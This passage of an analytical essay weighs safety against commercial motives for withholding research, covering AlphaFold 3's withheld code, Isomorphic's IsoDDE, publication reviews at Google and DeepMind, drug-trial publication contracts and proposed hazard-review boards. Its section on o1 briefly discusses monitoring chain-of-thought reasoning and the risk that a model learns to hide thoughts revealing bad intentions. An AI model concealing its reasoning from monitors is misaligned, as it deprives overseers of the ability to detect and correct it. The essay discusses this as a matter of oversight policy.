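The safety and competition grounds came from different organisations in the case of AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures that proteins form with other molecules, including DNA, RNA and potential drugs. Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs published the system in Nature on 8 May 2024, when Demis Hassabis was chief executive of both. Isomorphic Labs was spun off in 2021 to apply DeepMind's AI to biological problems such as drug discovery. The developers withheld AlphaFold 3's code and weights, although its predecessor, AlphaFold 2, had come with open code.

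They instead offered pseudocode, an outline of the algorithms that a programmer must turn into working software, and a free website for non-commercial use. The website at first allowed ten predictions a day and accepted only a fixed list of small molecules, so scientists could not use it to test the system on new drug candidates, although predictions of that kind were among the paper's central claims.

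When Nature's editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, defended the decision to publish the AlphaFold3 paper without code, she said that the journal considers many factors, "including the potential implications for biosecurity" and the ethical challenges (Retraction Watch, *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability*). DeepMind's vice-president of research, Pushmeet Kohli, told Nature that the company had to balance scientific access against Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery, according to *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*, an Undark essay republished by ASBMB. The essay points out that DeepMind never explicitly named biosecurity as its reason for limiting access.

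DeepMind published a biosecurity assessment on the same day as the AlphaFold 3 paper. Griffin, Howard and colleagues (2024), in *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3*, concluded that the system could be "safely released" and did not materially increase risk compared with existing structure-prediction tools. A team responsible for ethics and safety worked on the assessment with the AlphaFold developers and outside experts, and DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council then reviewed it. The company consulted more than 50 experts during the project. They compared AlphaFold 3 with public resources such as the Protein Data Bank, which already held structures from viruses and other pathogens. They also stressed that AlphaFold 3 predicted structures and could not design new proteins.

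Nature and DeepMind may have disagreed less than it appears, although the journal seemed to raise a danger that the developer had just judged immaterial. Griffin and colleagues described a release through the website, where DeepMind could block requests, and their conclusion may not have covered code that anyone could alter. Skipper was describing how Nature makes such decisions in general, and she did not say that biosecurity had settled this one. Nature may also have been more cautious than DeepMind. But John Jumper, a senior author of the paper, told the press that the benefits far outweighed the marginal biosecurity risks, according to Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News' *AlphaFold 3 angst*. The developers did not give a safety reason for keeping the code back, although they had several chances to do so.

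The handling of a peer reviewer's requests for code also suggests a commercial motive. Roland Dunbrack of the Fox Chase Cancer Center reviewed the paper for Nature and repeatedly asked for the code but didn't get it. He told the editors that publishing without it would be a mistake, and he did not get to review the revised version. Letting one scientist read the code in confidence would add little to the risk of a biological attack, but he could learn something useful to a competitor. It isn't clear from these accounts whether the developers refused his requests or the journal never pressed them.

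Dunbrack then joined nine other scientists in an open letter, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility* (Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues). They accepted that companies may profit from their inventions, but objected to Nature publishing results that nobody could reproduce. They thought the AlphaFold3 paper's level of disclosure suited an announcement on a company website, and estimated that turning the pseudocode into working software would take months. The letter had more than 1,000 signatures by the end of May.

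The developers gave way about a week after publication. According to a footnote in the letter, they announced after it had passed 500 signatures that they would release the model, including its weights, for academic use within six months. Nature defended itself in an editorial, arguing that most research is privately funded and never reaches a peer-reviewed journal, so journals should work with companies to change that. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist at Columbia University, replied that Nature seemed to hold academics to a stricter standard, according to Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News.

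As promised, Google DeepMind made the code and weights available for academic use, announcing this on 11 November in an update to *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life’s molecules*. According to Nature's *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*, anyone could download the code for non-commercial purposes, but only academic scientists could get the weights, and they had to request them. The article also reported that the company had originally defended the website as a balance between research access and its commercial interests.

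The terms in Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3* request form forbid commercial use, sharing the weights outside the user's organisation, and using the system's output to train similar models. Google DeepMind continued to offer the website, which covers a narrower range of molecules. The table compares how the main restrictions would affect a commercial competitor and a person trying to make a weapon.

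| Restriction | Commercial competitor | Person seeking a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Website blocks a few viral sequences | Almost no effect | Stops some predictions |
| Website accepts only listed small molecules | Cannot test new drugs | Cannot test new toxins |
| No commercial use | Barred | Little effect, as such a person would ignore the terms |
| No training of similar models on the output | Barred from a cheap way to catch up | Little effect |
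| Weights only for academics who apply | Excluded | Must pass an affiliation check |

Only the first restriction makes sense purely as a safety measure, and Griffin and colleagues presented it as an experiment for future, riskier models. The limit on small molecules and the affiliation check could serve either safety or competition. The bans on commercial use and on training similar models protect Isomorphic and DeepMind but would do little to deter a criminal.

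On the available evidence, DeepMind's decision was therefore mainly commercial, and the company was fairly open about that. The confusion arose because Nature applied a general policy that included safety grounds to a decision the developers explained in commercial terms. A journal that waives its rule on code could avoid such confusion by asking the authors which ground they rely on and publishing their answer.

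### The successor that Isomorphic kept

By 2026 Isomorphic no longer had to take a journal's rules into account. On 10 February it announced a more powerful system, the Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine (IsoDDE), and offered "a glimpse at a subset" of what the system could do (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). The 27-page technical report gave the system's results but little insight into how to achieve them.

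Max Jaderberg, the company's president, called the models behind it "profoundly different" from other efforts and attributed the progress to computing power, data and algorithms. The company had no plans to reveal more, according to *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, a Nature report reprinted in Scientific American. The company had drug-development deals with Johnson & Johnson, Eli Lilly and Novartis that could be worth billions of pounds. The article mentions no safety reason for the secrecy.

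AlQuraishi considered IsoDDE a major advance but complained that "we know nothing of the details". He was most impressed by its predictions for molecules very different from those in its training data, which suggested to him that Isomorphic had done something new. Gabriele Corso, who helped develop the open-source model Boltz-2, doubted that private data explained the results and expected other teams to match and eventually surpass them. If he is right, secrecy will give Isomorphic a temporary lead, as trade secrecy usually does.

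The same company withheld far more about IsoDDE in 2026 than it had about AlphaFold 3 in 2024, although both systems address the same kind of problem, and it apparently saw no need to mention danger. Commercial interest is evidently enough to explain this kind of secrecy, which makes it less likely that biosecurity was needed to explain the missing AlphaFold 3 code.

Isomorphic was open about its commercial reasons, so it cannot be accused of using safety as a pretext. But a company that withholds work for commercial reasons has no need to explain whether the work is also dangerous. IsoDDE does more than AlphaFold 3, so DeepMind's 2024 assessment of the older system does not automatically apply to it. Outsiders would have to rely on the company's own judgement about whether IsoDDE could help someone design a harmful molecule.

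### The hidden reasoning of o1

OpenAI gave a more informative mix of reasons in September 2024, when it introduced o1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. In *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, the company said it would hide this raw chain of thought and show users a summary instead. Its reasons included user experience, "competitive advantage" and the option of monitoring the chain of thought. The decision concerned a product's output, so it is relevant to research papers only as an example of how a company can state its reasons.

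If a company trains a model to keep its written reasoning polite and compliant, the model may learn to leave out the thoughts that would reveal bad intentions. OpenAI wanted to avoid this training so that it could monitor the reasoning, but it did not want users to see the objectionable material that the reasoning might then contain. It also had a commercial reason to hide the reasoning, since competitors could collect it and train their own models on it.

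OpenAI's list of reasons is better than the sentence about GPT-4 because critics can test each reason separately. Monitoring, for instance, may justify hiding raw text from the public, but it does not justify hiding that text from a researcher who has agreed to keep it confidential. OpenAI still did not say which reasons would have been enough on their own.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model that showed its reasoning, and the next month OpenAI began to display fuller summaries for its o3-mini model. In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, called gpt-oss, whose complete reasoning any developer could read, while its hosted flagship models still provided only summaries. OpenAI advised developers not to show the raw text directly to ordinary users, so its worry about objectionable content was probably real. But it let developers see the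 raw reasoning of the models it gave away and withheld the reasoning of the models it sold, as one would expect if competition was a major reason for withholding it.

### Signs of pretext and their innocent explanations

Members of a publication review may give different reasons for the same decision because each honestly reports the part he or she handled. For example, a biosecurity specialist may remember the discussion of pathogens, while a product manager remembers the discussion of rivals. Such disagreement doesn't prove that someone is hiding the true reason, though critics often treat it as proof.

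Disagreement is more informative when one party cites a hazard and a different party has assessed it. For example, Nature's editor raised biosecurity concerns, but the organisation that had studied the matter found no material increase in risk. Disagreement is also more informative when someone with authority over the decision ranks the reasons in a way that goes against the company's interest, as Sutskever did.

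Another sign is a restriction that does not fit the hazard. It may prevent harmless uses, as the ban on commercial use of AlphaFold 3 does, or leave the danger largely untouched. Some restrictions fit poorly because the company has no practical way to identify dangerous users, so it excludes a whole category that it can identify. A company may also sincerely hold both reasons and write terms to serve both, so some of the terms will have nothing to do with safety. The useful test is whether at least one restriction would make sense if the company had no competitors. If none would, safety had no visible effect on the terms.

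A quick reversal under criticism casts doubt on a company's safety reason, because complaints from scientists do not reduce a real hazard. A protest with a thousand signatures does raise the commercial cost of secrecy, which gives a company that was protecting its market a reason to give way. But critics may also show that the work was more useful than the company had realised, or that a safer form of release was possible, and a sincere company should then change its mind. Some reversals were planned from the start, as OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 partly was. Others are narrower than the headlines suggest. When Anthropic retreated over Claude Fable 5, it apologised for hiding the limits and made them visible, but kept them in place.

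One way to tell these explanations apart is to ask what the company says has changed. A company that withheld code because of a hazard should be able to point to a new safeguard, a new assessment or a better estimate of the benefits. In Wankowicz and colleagues' account of the promise to release AlphaFold 3, the developers gave a deadline and an academic audience but named no change in the risk. This is consistent with the fact that they had never claimed a hazard.

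A sign is evidence of pretext only to the extent that it appears more often when a safety claim is a pretext than when it is sincere. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 of 120 safety claims are pretexts, and that companies quickly reverse half of those decisions but only a quarter of the sincere ones. Each group would then have 20 quick reversals, so a quick reversal would raise the chance of pretext from one in three to one in two. That is enough to justify investigating a decision, but not enough to conclude that its safety claim was a pretext.

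If restrictions that do not fit the hazard are three times as common among pretexts as among genuine safety decisions, finding one alongside a reversal would raise the chance of a pretext to three in four. That calculation holds only if the two signs are independent, and often they are not. A badly designed restriction attracts criticism, which leads the company to reverse it, so an observer who counts both signs may be counting the same mistake twice.

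These signs are also easier to find in companies that say more in public. OpenAI's critics can quote its chief scientist because he answered reporters' questions, and they can compare DeepMind's restrictions with its risk assessment because DeepMind published the assessment. A company that lets one lawyer speak for it, releases no assessment and never reverses a decision will show none of these signs, whatever its motives.

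## What happens when commercial staff can block a paper

Companies rarely describe the arguments that precede a paper's publication, but several employees at Google and OpenAI have told journalists what happened to papers when commercial staff (those responsible for products, contracts and public image) had a say. Most of these employees were unnamed, and some had fallen out with their employer. Nobody has counted how often commercial staff get their way at an AI company, but medical researchers have collected some figures in their own field, where drug companies often hold rights over the results of trials they pay for.

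### Google's review of sensitive topics

In 2020, Google added a review for "sensitive topics" to its existing check of scientists' papers for trade secrets. According to Reuters' *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), Google asked researchers on internal webpages to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing subjects such as facial analysis or the categorisation of people by race, gender or political affiliation. The sensitive topics also included China, Israel, COVID-19, the oil industry, self-driving vehicles, recommendation systems and bias in Google's own services. Google explained that "seemingly inoffensive projects" increasingly raised "ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues". Apart from the ethical issues, these are problems for Google rather than dangers to the public, and the legal, policy and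 public relations teams were suited to judging them.

In at least three cases, Google asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. A senior manager told researchers writing a paper on recommendation systems, which choose what people see on services such as YouTube, to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they need not hide from the real challenges. The researchers then removed every reference to Google products. Their draft had raised concerns that such systems could promote disinformation, discriminatory results and political polarisation. In the published version, they wrote instead that the systems could promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content".

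Researchers softened a reference to Google Translate's mistakes in a paper on translation after company reviewers asked them to. Another group had found that AI systems could repeat personal data and copyrighted text from their training data. After more than 100 emails with reviewers, the group removed a passage on how this might infringe copyright or break European privacy law, and Google published the paper. The deleted passage would mainly have helped someone who wanted to sue. If anything in the paper was hazardous, it was the finding about personal data, which stayed in.

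All three papers appeared, so an outsider looking for missing research would have found nothing wrong. Editing is harder to detect than refusal because readers cannot compare the paper with its draft. Google also wanted researchers to consult the three teams before starting work, and a project dropped at that stage leaves no draft.

Google declined to comment on the Reuters story. Jeff Dean, then a senior vice-president, had said earlier that month that the company supported research on AI ethics and was improving its paper reviews because "too many checks and balances can become cumbersome". He counted more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year. The three known interventions are few by comparison, though reporters only learn of the cases that someone leaks.

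Dean was responding to the departure of Timnit Gebru, who led Google's AI ethics team with Margaret Mitchell. Gebru said Google had fired her for questioning an order not to publish a paper on how language AI could disadvantage marginalised groups, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Dean complained that the paper dwelt on potential harms and ignored efforts to address them. A scientific referee might have written the same thing, but Dean was also an executive of the company that sold the technology, and we cannot tell from the criticism alone which role he was acting in. Mitchell told Reuters that blocking papers on grounds "not in line with high-quality peer review" amounted to censorship. Reuters could not establish whether Gebru's paper had gone through the sensitive-topics review.

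### DeepMind's embargo

Google's sensitive-topics review mostly protected its reputation, while the rules the Financial Times reported at Google DeepMind in April 2025 were aimed more at keeping research from competitors. The newspaper relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). According to the report, as quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), the company had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher could not imagine the company now releasing "the transformer papers", Google's 2017 work that introduced the design behind ChatGPT and most of its rivals.

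A fixed embargo suits commercial reasons for withholding a paper better than safety reasons. Six months may be long enough to launch a product or keep a lead, but the time needed to build a defence varies with the danger, and nothing in the press accounts links the end of the embargo to a defence. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that DeepMind refused to publish some other papers at all, including ones with sensitive information about its Gemini models. Withholding them could protect a trade secret or a reputation, depending on the information.

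Requiring several people to approve a paper can block a lot of research even if each of them approves most papers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a paper needs approval from four people, each of whom would approve 80% of papers. If they decide independently, only about 41% of papers get through. Real reviewers agree more often than that, so more papers would get through, but the author still has to persuade every reviewer. Reviewers also gain little by approving a paper. A product manager may be blamed if a rival copies a published method, but nobody outside the company will complain about a paper they never knew existed.

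DeepMind also held back work showing that Google's models performed worse than others, and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Suppressing the first kind of result protects Google's image, but suppressing the second is more surprising, since publishing it could embarrass a competitor. An employee told the Financial Times that DeepMind had blocked a paper on vulnerabilities in ChatGPT because publishing it would look like a hostile tit-for-tat. A person close to the company said in response that DeepMind did not block papers about security flaws, and routinely published them under a "responsible disclosure" policy that gives the affected company time to fix the flaws first.

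The employee described a reputational ground and the company's defender described a hazard ground, possibly for the same delay. A company that is waiting for a repair has to tell OpenAI about the flaw and can publish once OpenAI has fixed it, while a company that fears a public quarrel might do neither. Knowing whether DeepMind contacted OpenAI, and whether the paper later came out, would probably be enough to settle the dispute without guessing at anyone's motives.

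Restrictive rules can also harm the company that makes them. Fortune's *Google DeepMind losing talent to rival AI labs, startups, new data show* (2026) reports that DeepMind's loss of staff coincided with its tighter publication rules, and that researchers at Zeki, which supplied the data, thought the rules might have weakened one of DeepMind's attractions. The evidence is little more than timing. A quarter of those who left in the past 12 months went to Anthropic, which said in 2023 that it generally did not publish its capabilities research, so freedom to publish is unlikely to have drawn most of them there.

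### OpenAI's economists and unpublished safety research

In December 2025, WIRED reported on a dispute over OpenAI's economic research. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* names Tom Cunningham among those who left in the dispute. Cunningham, a data scientist, moved to METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangers. OpenAI answered that it had widened the team's scope. That is compatible with the complaint that it had grown hesitant to publish bad news, because a team can take on more subjects and still publish fewer awkward results.

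OpenAI has since published at least one awkward result. Its economists found that 18% of jobs face a high near-term risk from AI, according to National Review's *A More Nuanced Analysis of AI's Effect on Jobs*. OpenAI's *The AI jobs transition framework* warned against both "overstating immediate disruption and understating long-run impact". This is good evidence against a general ban on publishing bad news. It is weaker evidence about what happened in 2025, because OpenAI published the result after the accusations had made silence more damaging. It also cannot show whether OpenAI withheld other findings.

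Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, said he hoped AI companies were not hiring economists only to promote the companies' views or amplify hype, according to Exame's *Empresas de IA estão contratando os melhores economistas do mundo* (2026). A company that hires for that purpose may never need to block a paper, because its researchers will already know which questions the company welcomes.

Research on how to make AI safe raises similar suspicions. A paper that mainly helps developers make their models safer does more for defenders than for attackers, so a company that withholds it cannot justify this by the paper's danger and must have some other reason. The reason may be commercial. Corporate customers want reliable models, and a company that knows how to make them may not want its rivals to learn. Makers of self-driving cars seem to behave this way. Sandhaus and colleagues found in 2025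 that these companies withheld crash data partly because knowledge about safety gave them a competitive advantage.

In 2025 a trainee safety researcher published online what current and former staff of AI companies had said when asked about publishing research. A former policy researcher at OpenAI described growing obstacles to publication, and said it was much harder to publish a problem without also publishing a solution. A rule like that would hold back work on problems that nobody yet knows how to solve. Another former OpenAI employee said that the team working on the control of very advanced AI had mostly been free to publish, though OpenAI later disbanded it. Two Anthropic researchers said that people there were largely free to publish safety work. One of them, asked in late 2023, described a policy of publishing it even when that hurt the company commercially.

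The author was confident that companies keep some safety research internal but much less confident about why. The evidence came from a handful of conversations, some possibly out of date, and the author thought innocent explanations probably accounted for most of the unpublished work. Writing a paper takes weeks that researchers could spend on the next experiment, and many results are too small to justify the time. Some safety research also improves a model's abilities, so a company might withhold it to avoid speeding up the AI race. The post is therefore stronger evidence that research goes unpublished than that commercial staff suppress it.

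### What drug companies could do to a paper

Medical research offers firmer numbers, because researchers must submit a clinical trial's plan, or protocol, to an ethics committee before they start. *Constraints on publication rights in industry-initiated clinical trials* (Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, JAMA, 2006) examined the protocols of 44 industry-initiated trials that committees in Copenhagen and Frederiksberg had approved in 1994 and 1995. In 22 of them, the sponsor owned the data, had to approve the manuscript, or both. Another 18 contained other constraints on publication. The sponsor could see the data as they accumulated in 16 trials, and could stop another 16 at any time and for any reason.

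The protocols gave sponsors ways to delay a paper without refusing it. A sponsor could ask for new analyses if it disagreed with the researchers' own, say it could not afford the analyses, or make the researchers wait for patent protection. Because patent protection is an ordinary reason for a short delay, a sponsor could also use it to hold up results it disliked.

Gøtzsche and colleagues recorded what sponsors were entitled to do, which may differ from what they did. The blog post *Evidence About How Commercial Firms Control the Research They "Sponsor"* (2006) explains that the sample from the 1990s contained only trials that had led to a publication. A trial that a sponsor had suppressed completely could not have been among the 44. The study is therefore good evidence of sponsors' power, but it can't be used to estimate how many trials disappeared.

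An association of drug companies publicly attacked the study and formally accused the researchers of scientific misconduct, according to Gornall (2009), in *Industry attack on academics*. Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues (2016), in *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights*, later found similar restrictions in a much larger sample. They examined 647 protocols for trials with industry involvement, which six ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved between 2000 and 2003. Of these protocols, 456 mentioned publication agreements, and 393 of those gave the company the right to disapprove or at least review papers.

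Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues (2021), in *Are investigators’ access to trial data and rights to publish restricted*, used freedom-of-information requests to obtain documents on 42 Danish trials from 2012 and 2013. Gøtzsche co-wrote the paper, so it was not an independent replication. The table compares the results.

| Study | Trials approved | Protocols | Strong control by the company | Any recorded constraint |
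|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gøtzsche and colleagues | 1994–95 | 44 | 50% (owns data or approves manuscript) | 91% |
| Gøtzsche and colleagues | 2004 | 44 | 61% (same measure) | 93% |
| Kasenda and colleagues | 2000–03 | 456 with an agreement | not counted separately | 86% (disapproval or review) |
| Paludan-Müller and colleagues | 2012–13 | 42 | 31% (authors must follow its comments) | 71% |

The percentages are not fully comparable. Kasenda and colleagues had planned to count vetoes separately from rights to review, but the wording in the protocols was so ambiguous that they merged the two. The 71% in the last row is lower only because Paludan-Müller and colleagues included trials that companies had partly supported, so it does not show an improvement. They found explicit constraints in 29 of the 32 trials that industry fully sponsored and in only one of the ten others, so companies evidently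 obtain control over publication when they are in a position to ask for it.

It is less clear whether companies use this power. As a rough check, counts published by Kasenda and colleagues show that 240 of the 393 trials in which the company could review or disapprove papers led to a journal article (61%), compared with 28 of the 39 trials with no constraints (72%). Companies sometimes blocking publication could explain the gap, but with only 39 trials in the smaller group, it could easily be due to chance. Academics had also sponsored most of the unconstrained trials, while companies had sponsored nearly all the others. Across the whole sample, 60% of trials were published whether industry or academics sponsored them.

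The evidence on disclosure is stronger. Kasenda and colleagues matched 268 published trials with protocols that described an agreement, and 197 of the articles did not mention it. In 25 articles, the authors' statement suggested that they had been free to publish as they wished, but 18 of the matching protocols contained a restriction. Paludan-Müller and colleagues found that none of the consent documents they read told patients about the constraints. They had to sign confidentiality agreements to see the files, and those agreements prevented them from publishing detailed examples.

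### What researchers admitted to delaying

In 1997, David Blumenthal and colleagues published a survey in JAMA of more than 2,000 academic life scientists. A fifth had delayed publication by more than six months, and 28% of those, or about 6% of everyone surveyed, had done so to "slow dissemination of undesired results", according to the summary in *Industry-University Collaborations in Canada, Japan, the UK and USA*. Blumenthal and colleagues meant the category to cover both delays imposed by sponsors and self-censorship by researchers, so the figure does not isolate commercial pressure.

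Boots Pharmaceuticals tried to stop the University of California, San Francisco, from publishing a paper it had sponsored, although the findings threatened only the company's sales. The paper showed that Boots's branded thyroid drug worked no better than generic versions.

Blumenthal also led a later survey of more than 1,800 life scientists, in which 44% of geneticists and 32% of the others reported withholding data. Those who withheld data were more likely to have industry ties beyond research funding, according to HealthDay's *Secrecy Becoming Common in Scientific Research*. The ties may not have caused the secrecy, because scientists with commercially valuable data are more likely to attract companies.

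Scientists also keep results secret when no company is involved. *Prepublication disclosure of scientific results* (2018), a survey of 7,103 academic researchers in nine fields, found that those who disclosed results early did so to get feedback, credit and collaborators, but that some withheld crucial results even when presenting their work in public. Much research also goes unpublished through neglect. *Why Are Medical and Health-Related Studies Not Being Published?* reports that about half of medical studies are never published, in many cases because the researchers failed to write them up and submit them. The absence of an AI paper therefore doesn't show by itself that commercial staff blocked it.

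### How far the medical evidence applies to AI

The figures on drug-trial contracts do not apply directly to AI companies. An academic who runs a drug trial works for a university, so the sponsor has to bargain for control over publication. An AI company employs its researchers and can normally forbid publication without a special clause, so counting vetoes in their employment contracts would reveal little. Outside evaluators are a closer parallel to the academics, because a company may be able to approve their reports on a model before publication.

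Medicine also has records that AI research lacks. Kasenda and colleagues could compare what was planned with what was published because ethics committees had kept the protocols. AI companies don't have to register experiments before running them, so outsiders don't know how many papers could have been published. Patients who volunteer for trials also accept personal risk partly to advance knowledge, which gives them a claim to see the results published. Most AI experiments involve no one with a comparable claim.

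The largest difference is that results about a thyroid drug, unlike some AI research, don't help anyone attack the public. The medical studies therefore show how commercial interests affect publication when safety gives almost no reason for secrecy. They cannot show how often a company would cite a hazard to hide a commercial motive. If anything, an AI company can do this more easily, because outsiders know that some of its research really is dangerous.

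The finding about disclosure probably does apply to AI. Medical authors often failed to mention a sponsor's control, and sometimes suggested there was none, even though journals and reporting guidelines called for disclosure. AI companies face weaker expectations to disclose, so a paper may have been edited for commercial reasons even if its authors don't mention it, as the Google cases also suggest.

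### The case for commercial review

Commercial staff can still have a useful role in publication. A company that publishes an invention before applying for a patent can lose the right to patent it in much of the world. It may also have promised customers or partners to keep their information confidential, and its researchers may not know all the terms. Lawyers can catch such problems, and product staff can correct factual errors about how a system works.

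Universities accept these reasons within limits. Most American and Canadian research universities let a sponsor delay a paper, usually for less than six months, to remove its own confidential information and prepare patent applications, according to *Industry-University Collaborations*. After a dispute between a researcher and a sponsor, the University of Toronto and its affiliated hospitals went further and banned contract clauses that let sponsors "suppress or otherwise censor research results". DeepMind's embargo is about as long as the delays universities allow, but it applies to papers because they are strategic, even when there is no patent to file.

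Contracts can also let a company comment on a paper without giving it control over the content. In 14 of the trials studied by Paludan-Müller and colleagues, the researchers could ignore the sponsor's comments, while in 13 others the researchers had to comply with them. A right to comment is enough for a company to point out an error or warn of a breach of contract.

Commercial staff have a reasonable claim to a veto when a paper's main result is a trade secret. A company that has spent a great deal on finding a cheaper way to train models cannot delete the method and still have a paper, and a six-month delay would only postpone the loss. If rivals could always copy such discoveries at once, companies would have less reason to pay for them. However, the public may still lose more from a veto than the company gains.

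Commercial staff have a much weaker claim to block a paper reporting that a product is biased, leaks personal data or may eliminate jobs. Such a paper usually contains little that a competitor could copy, and the company's investment depends on keeping the finding secret only in the sense that customers might buy less if they knew. A commercial reviewer could still ask to leave out a few details of the system, but would have no trade-secret reason to object to the conclusion.

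## Separating hazard review from commercial review inside a company

Commercial staff may know things about a paper that their company should consider, but that knowledge does not qualify them to judge whether the paper is dangerous. A company could assign hazard review and commercial review to different people and set up a firewall, a rule that keeps one group of reviewers from influencing the other. The firewall has to block pressure to publish as well as pressure to withhold, because commercial staff may push for either.

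No AI company appears to have publicly described a publication process that separates hazard review from commercial review. The evidence comes instead from two proposals, the rules for biology laboratories, and promises OpenAI made in 2025 about its directors.

### A safety board that also counts corporate interests

After arguing for secrecy, Wasil and colleagues proposed a catastrophic risk review board to advise a company's leaders on which papers and models to share. The board would have at least one member from the technical safety team, which tries to keep AI systems under control, one from the governance team, which studies long-term policy, and one from the security team.

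In their example, five volunteers from these teams receive a draft. They read the abstract, skim the relevant parts and exempt the paper if it clearly needs no review. Otherwise they read it in full, consider the short-term and long-term consequences of sharing it, and write a report to the company's leaders. They can recommend publishing the paper, withholding it, or publishing it with some details removed. The leaders then decide, unless the company has chosen to make the board's decisions binding.

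Wasil and colleagues expected this to take little work. OpenAI's research index listed only 18 publications for 2022, and they thought a board would send between three and ten decisions to full review. They suggested a deadline of about two weeks and wanted researchers to consult the board before starting a project, when changing course is easier.

The plan largely separates safety reviewers from commercial staff, since no product manager, lawyer or press officer needs to sit on this board. But Wasil and colleagues tell the board to consider both catastrophic risks and "corporate interests", so safety and commercial grounds for secrecy remain mixed. A board of safety specialists would have to guess about the market, and it could advise secrecy partly to protect revenue. The company's leaders could then announce that their safety experts had recommended secrecy.

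Wasil and colleagues probably include corporate interests because they want companies to adopt the board, and leaders may ignore advisers who take no account of the business. But leaders already know their own commercial interests and can weigh them after they receive the safety advice.

The questionnaire that Wasil and colleagues wrote for these decisions comes closer to a pure hazard review. Its questions cover how others could misuse the work, whether careless developers would benefit, and whether an alternative to full disclosure would achieve the same good. Reviewers also imagine that the release led to a catastrophe, such as an incident with 1,000 deaths, and explain what might have happened. None of the questions is about lost revenue, but commercial concerns can still enter through the race argument. One question is whether the work would help the company build advanced AI if a different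 group had released it, and the answer would be "yes" for many trade secrets.

Wasil and colleagues also recognise that a reviewer who knows the leaders are excited about a paper may fear retaliation for opposing it. They want leaders to support the board, discuss disagreements openly and give members a way to send feedback. These are sensible habits, but they do little to protect a reviewer from leaders who are willing to retaliate.

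### Appointment, access, override and pay

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) discusses a broader body that could oversee publications, among other things. The paper focuses mainly on harm to large groups of people and less on a company's financial losses, lawsuits or reputation. A board with those priorities would leave commercial questions to someone else.

A company can influence a board for years by choosing its members. Schuett and colleagues think a board is more independent if it appoints its own later members. They would allow removing a member only by a special majority and for a special reason, such as a breach of the code of conduct, and never for how the member decided a case. The initial choice matters too. Google put two controversial people on an external advisory council for AI, employees petitioned against them, and Google shut the council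 down a week after announcing it.

It is harder to decide whom the reviewers should report to. A panel of employees can get information easily and understands how the company works, but senior managers can disband it, and its members may find it hard to speak openly about risks when the remedy would reduce profits. Google DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee seems to be such a panel. According to Wasil and colleagues, it meets every two weeks to discuss projects, papers and collaborations. An external board can make binding decisions under a contract, but it takes longer to get information, and Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to accept one. A company that did accept one and then ignored a binding decision would at most be legally liable for breach of contract.

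A hazard panel for papers probably has to be internal because it has to read drafts quickly. It could still report to a committee of directors instead of the executives who run the products.

The panel needs to see the full draft, the test results behind it and the authors' answers to its questions. It doesn't need sales forecasts, launch dates or the commercial reviewers' opinions, all of which would show it which answer the company wanted. The company also has to limit the number of readers. Wasil and colleagues imagine that each employee has a 99.5% chance of keeping a secret. If those chances are independent, a secret known to five people has about a 2.5% chance of leaking, and one known to 500 people has a 92% chance. (For 100 people they give 60%, but that is the chance that the secret stays safe. The chance of a leak is about 39%.)

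The company must also decide who can overrule the panel. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a company's directors could override an ethics board only with the same voting majority the board had achieved. If four of five panel members voted to withhold a paper, for example, four-fifths of the directors would have to vote to release it. This rule makes an override harder, but it has no effect if the company never consults the panel. Axon, which makes Tasers, had an ethics board for AI and policing. In 2022 the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board, and nine of the board's 11 members resigned. A firewall for papers therefore needs a rule that nobody can publish or reject a paper until the hazard panel has had a chance to see it.

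Members who are employees also need protection in their pay and promotion. At a minimum, the managers whose papers or products they review should not appraise them or set their bonuses. Outside members need to be paid if they are to spend much time on the work. Axon paid members $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended. Meta funds its Oversight Board, which rules on content on Facebook and Instagram, through a trust. The trust funds a separate company that contracts with the members, so Meta does not pay them directly, although it appoints the trustees.

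Shares in the company are harder to deal with. A reviewer who owns them gains both when secrecy protects a product and when a well-timed paper helps sell one. Few employees would join a panel if they had to give up their shares, so the company would need at least some members who never had any.

### How biology treats interested reviewers

Wasil and colleagues took the idea for their board from publication review in biology. But the most detailed American membership rules are for committees that approve experiments, so they apply to AI papers only by analogy.

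An institution that follows the NIH Guidelines, the federal rules for research with recombinant DNA, must have a biosafety committee. The April 2024 edition requires at least five members, including at least two who represent the surrounding community and have no other connection with the institution. Members who work on a project, or have a direct financial interest in it, may answer the committee's questions but must otherwise recuse themselves from the review. The 2024 federal policy on dual-use research, meaning work that others could turn to harm, had a similar recusal rule. A presidential order of May 2025 directed the White House science office to revise or replace that policy, so its rule is better treated as a precedent than as settled law.

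A ban on direct financial interests works well at a university, where most professors gain nothing from a colleague's experiment. At an AI company, almost every employee benefits when the company does well. A broad ban would leave almost nobody to review a paper, and a narrow one would exclude only the paper's authors and a few product managers. Outside members therefore matter more at an AI company than at a university. Three employees on a panel of five can outvote the two outsiders every time, but they still have to explain their decisions to people whose income does not depend on the company.

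### OpenAI's promise to keep money out of safety decisions

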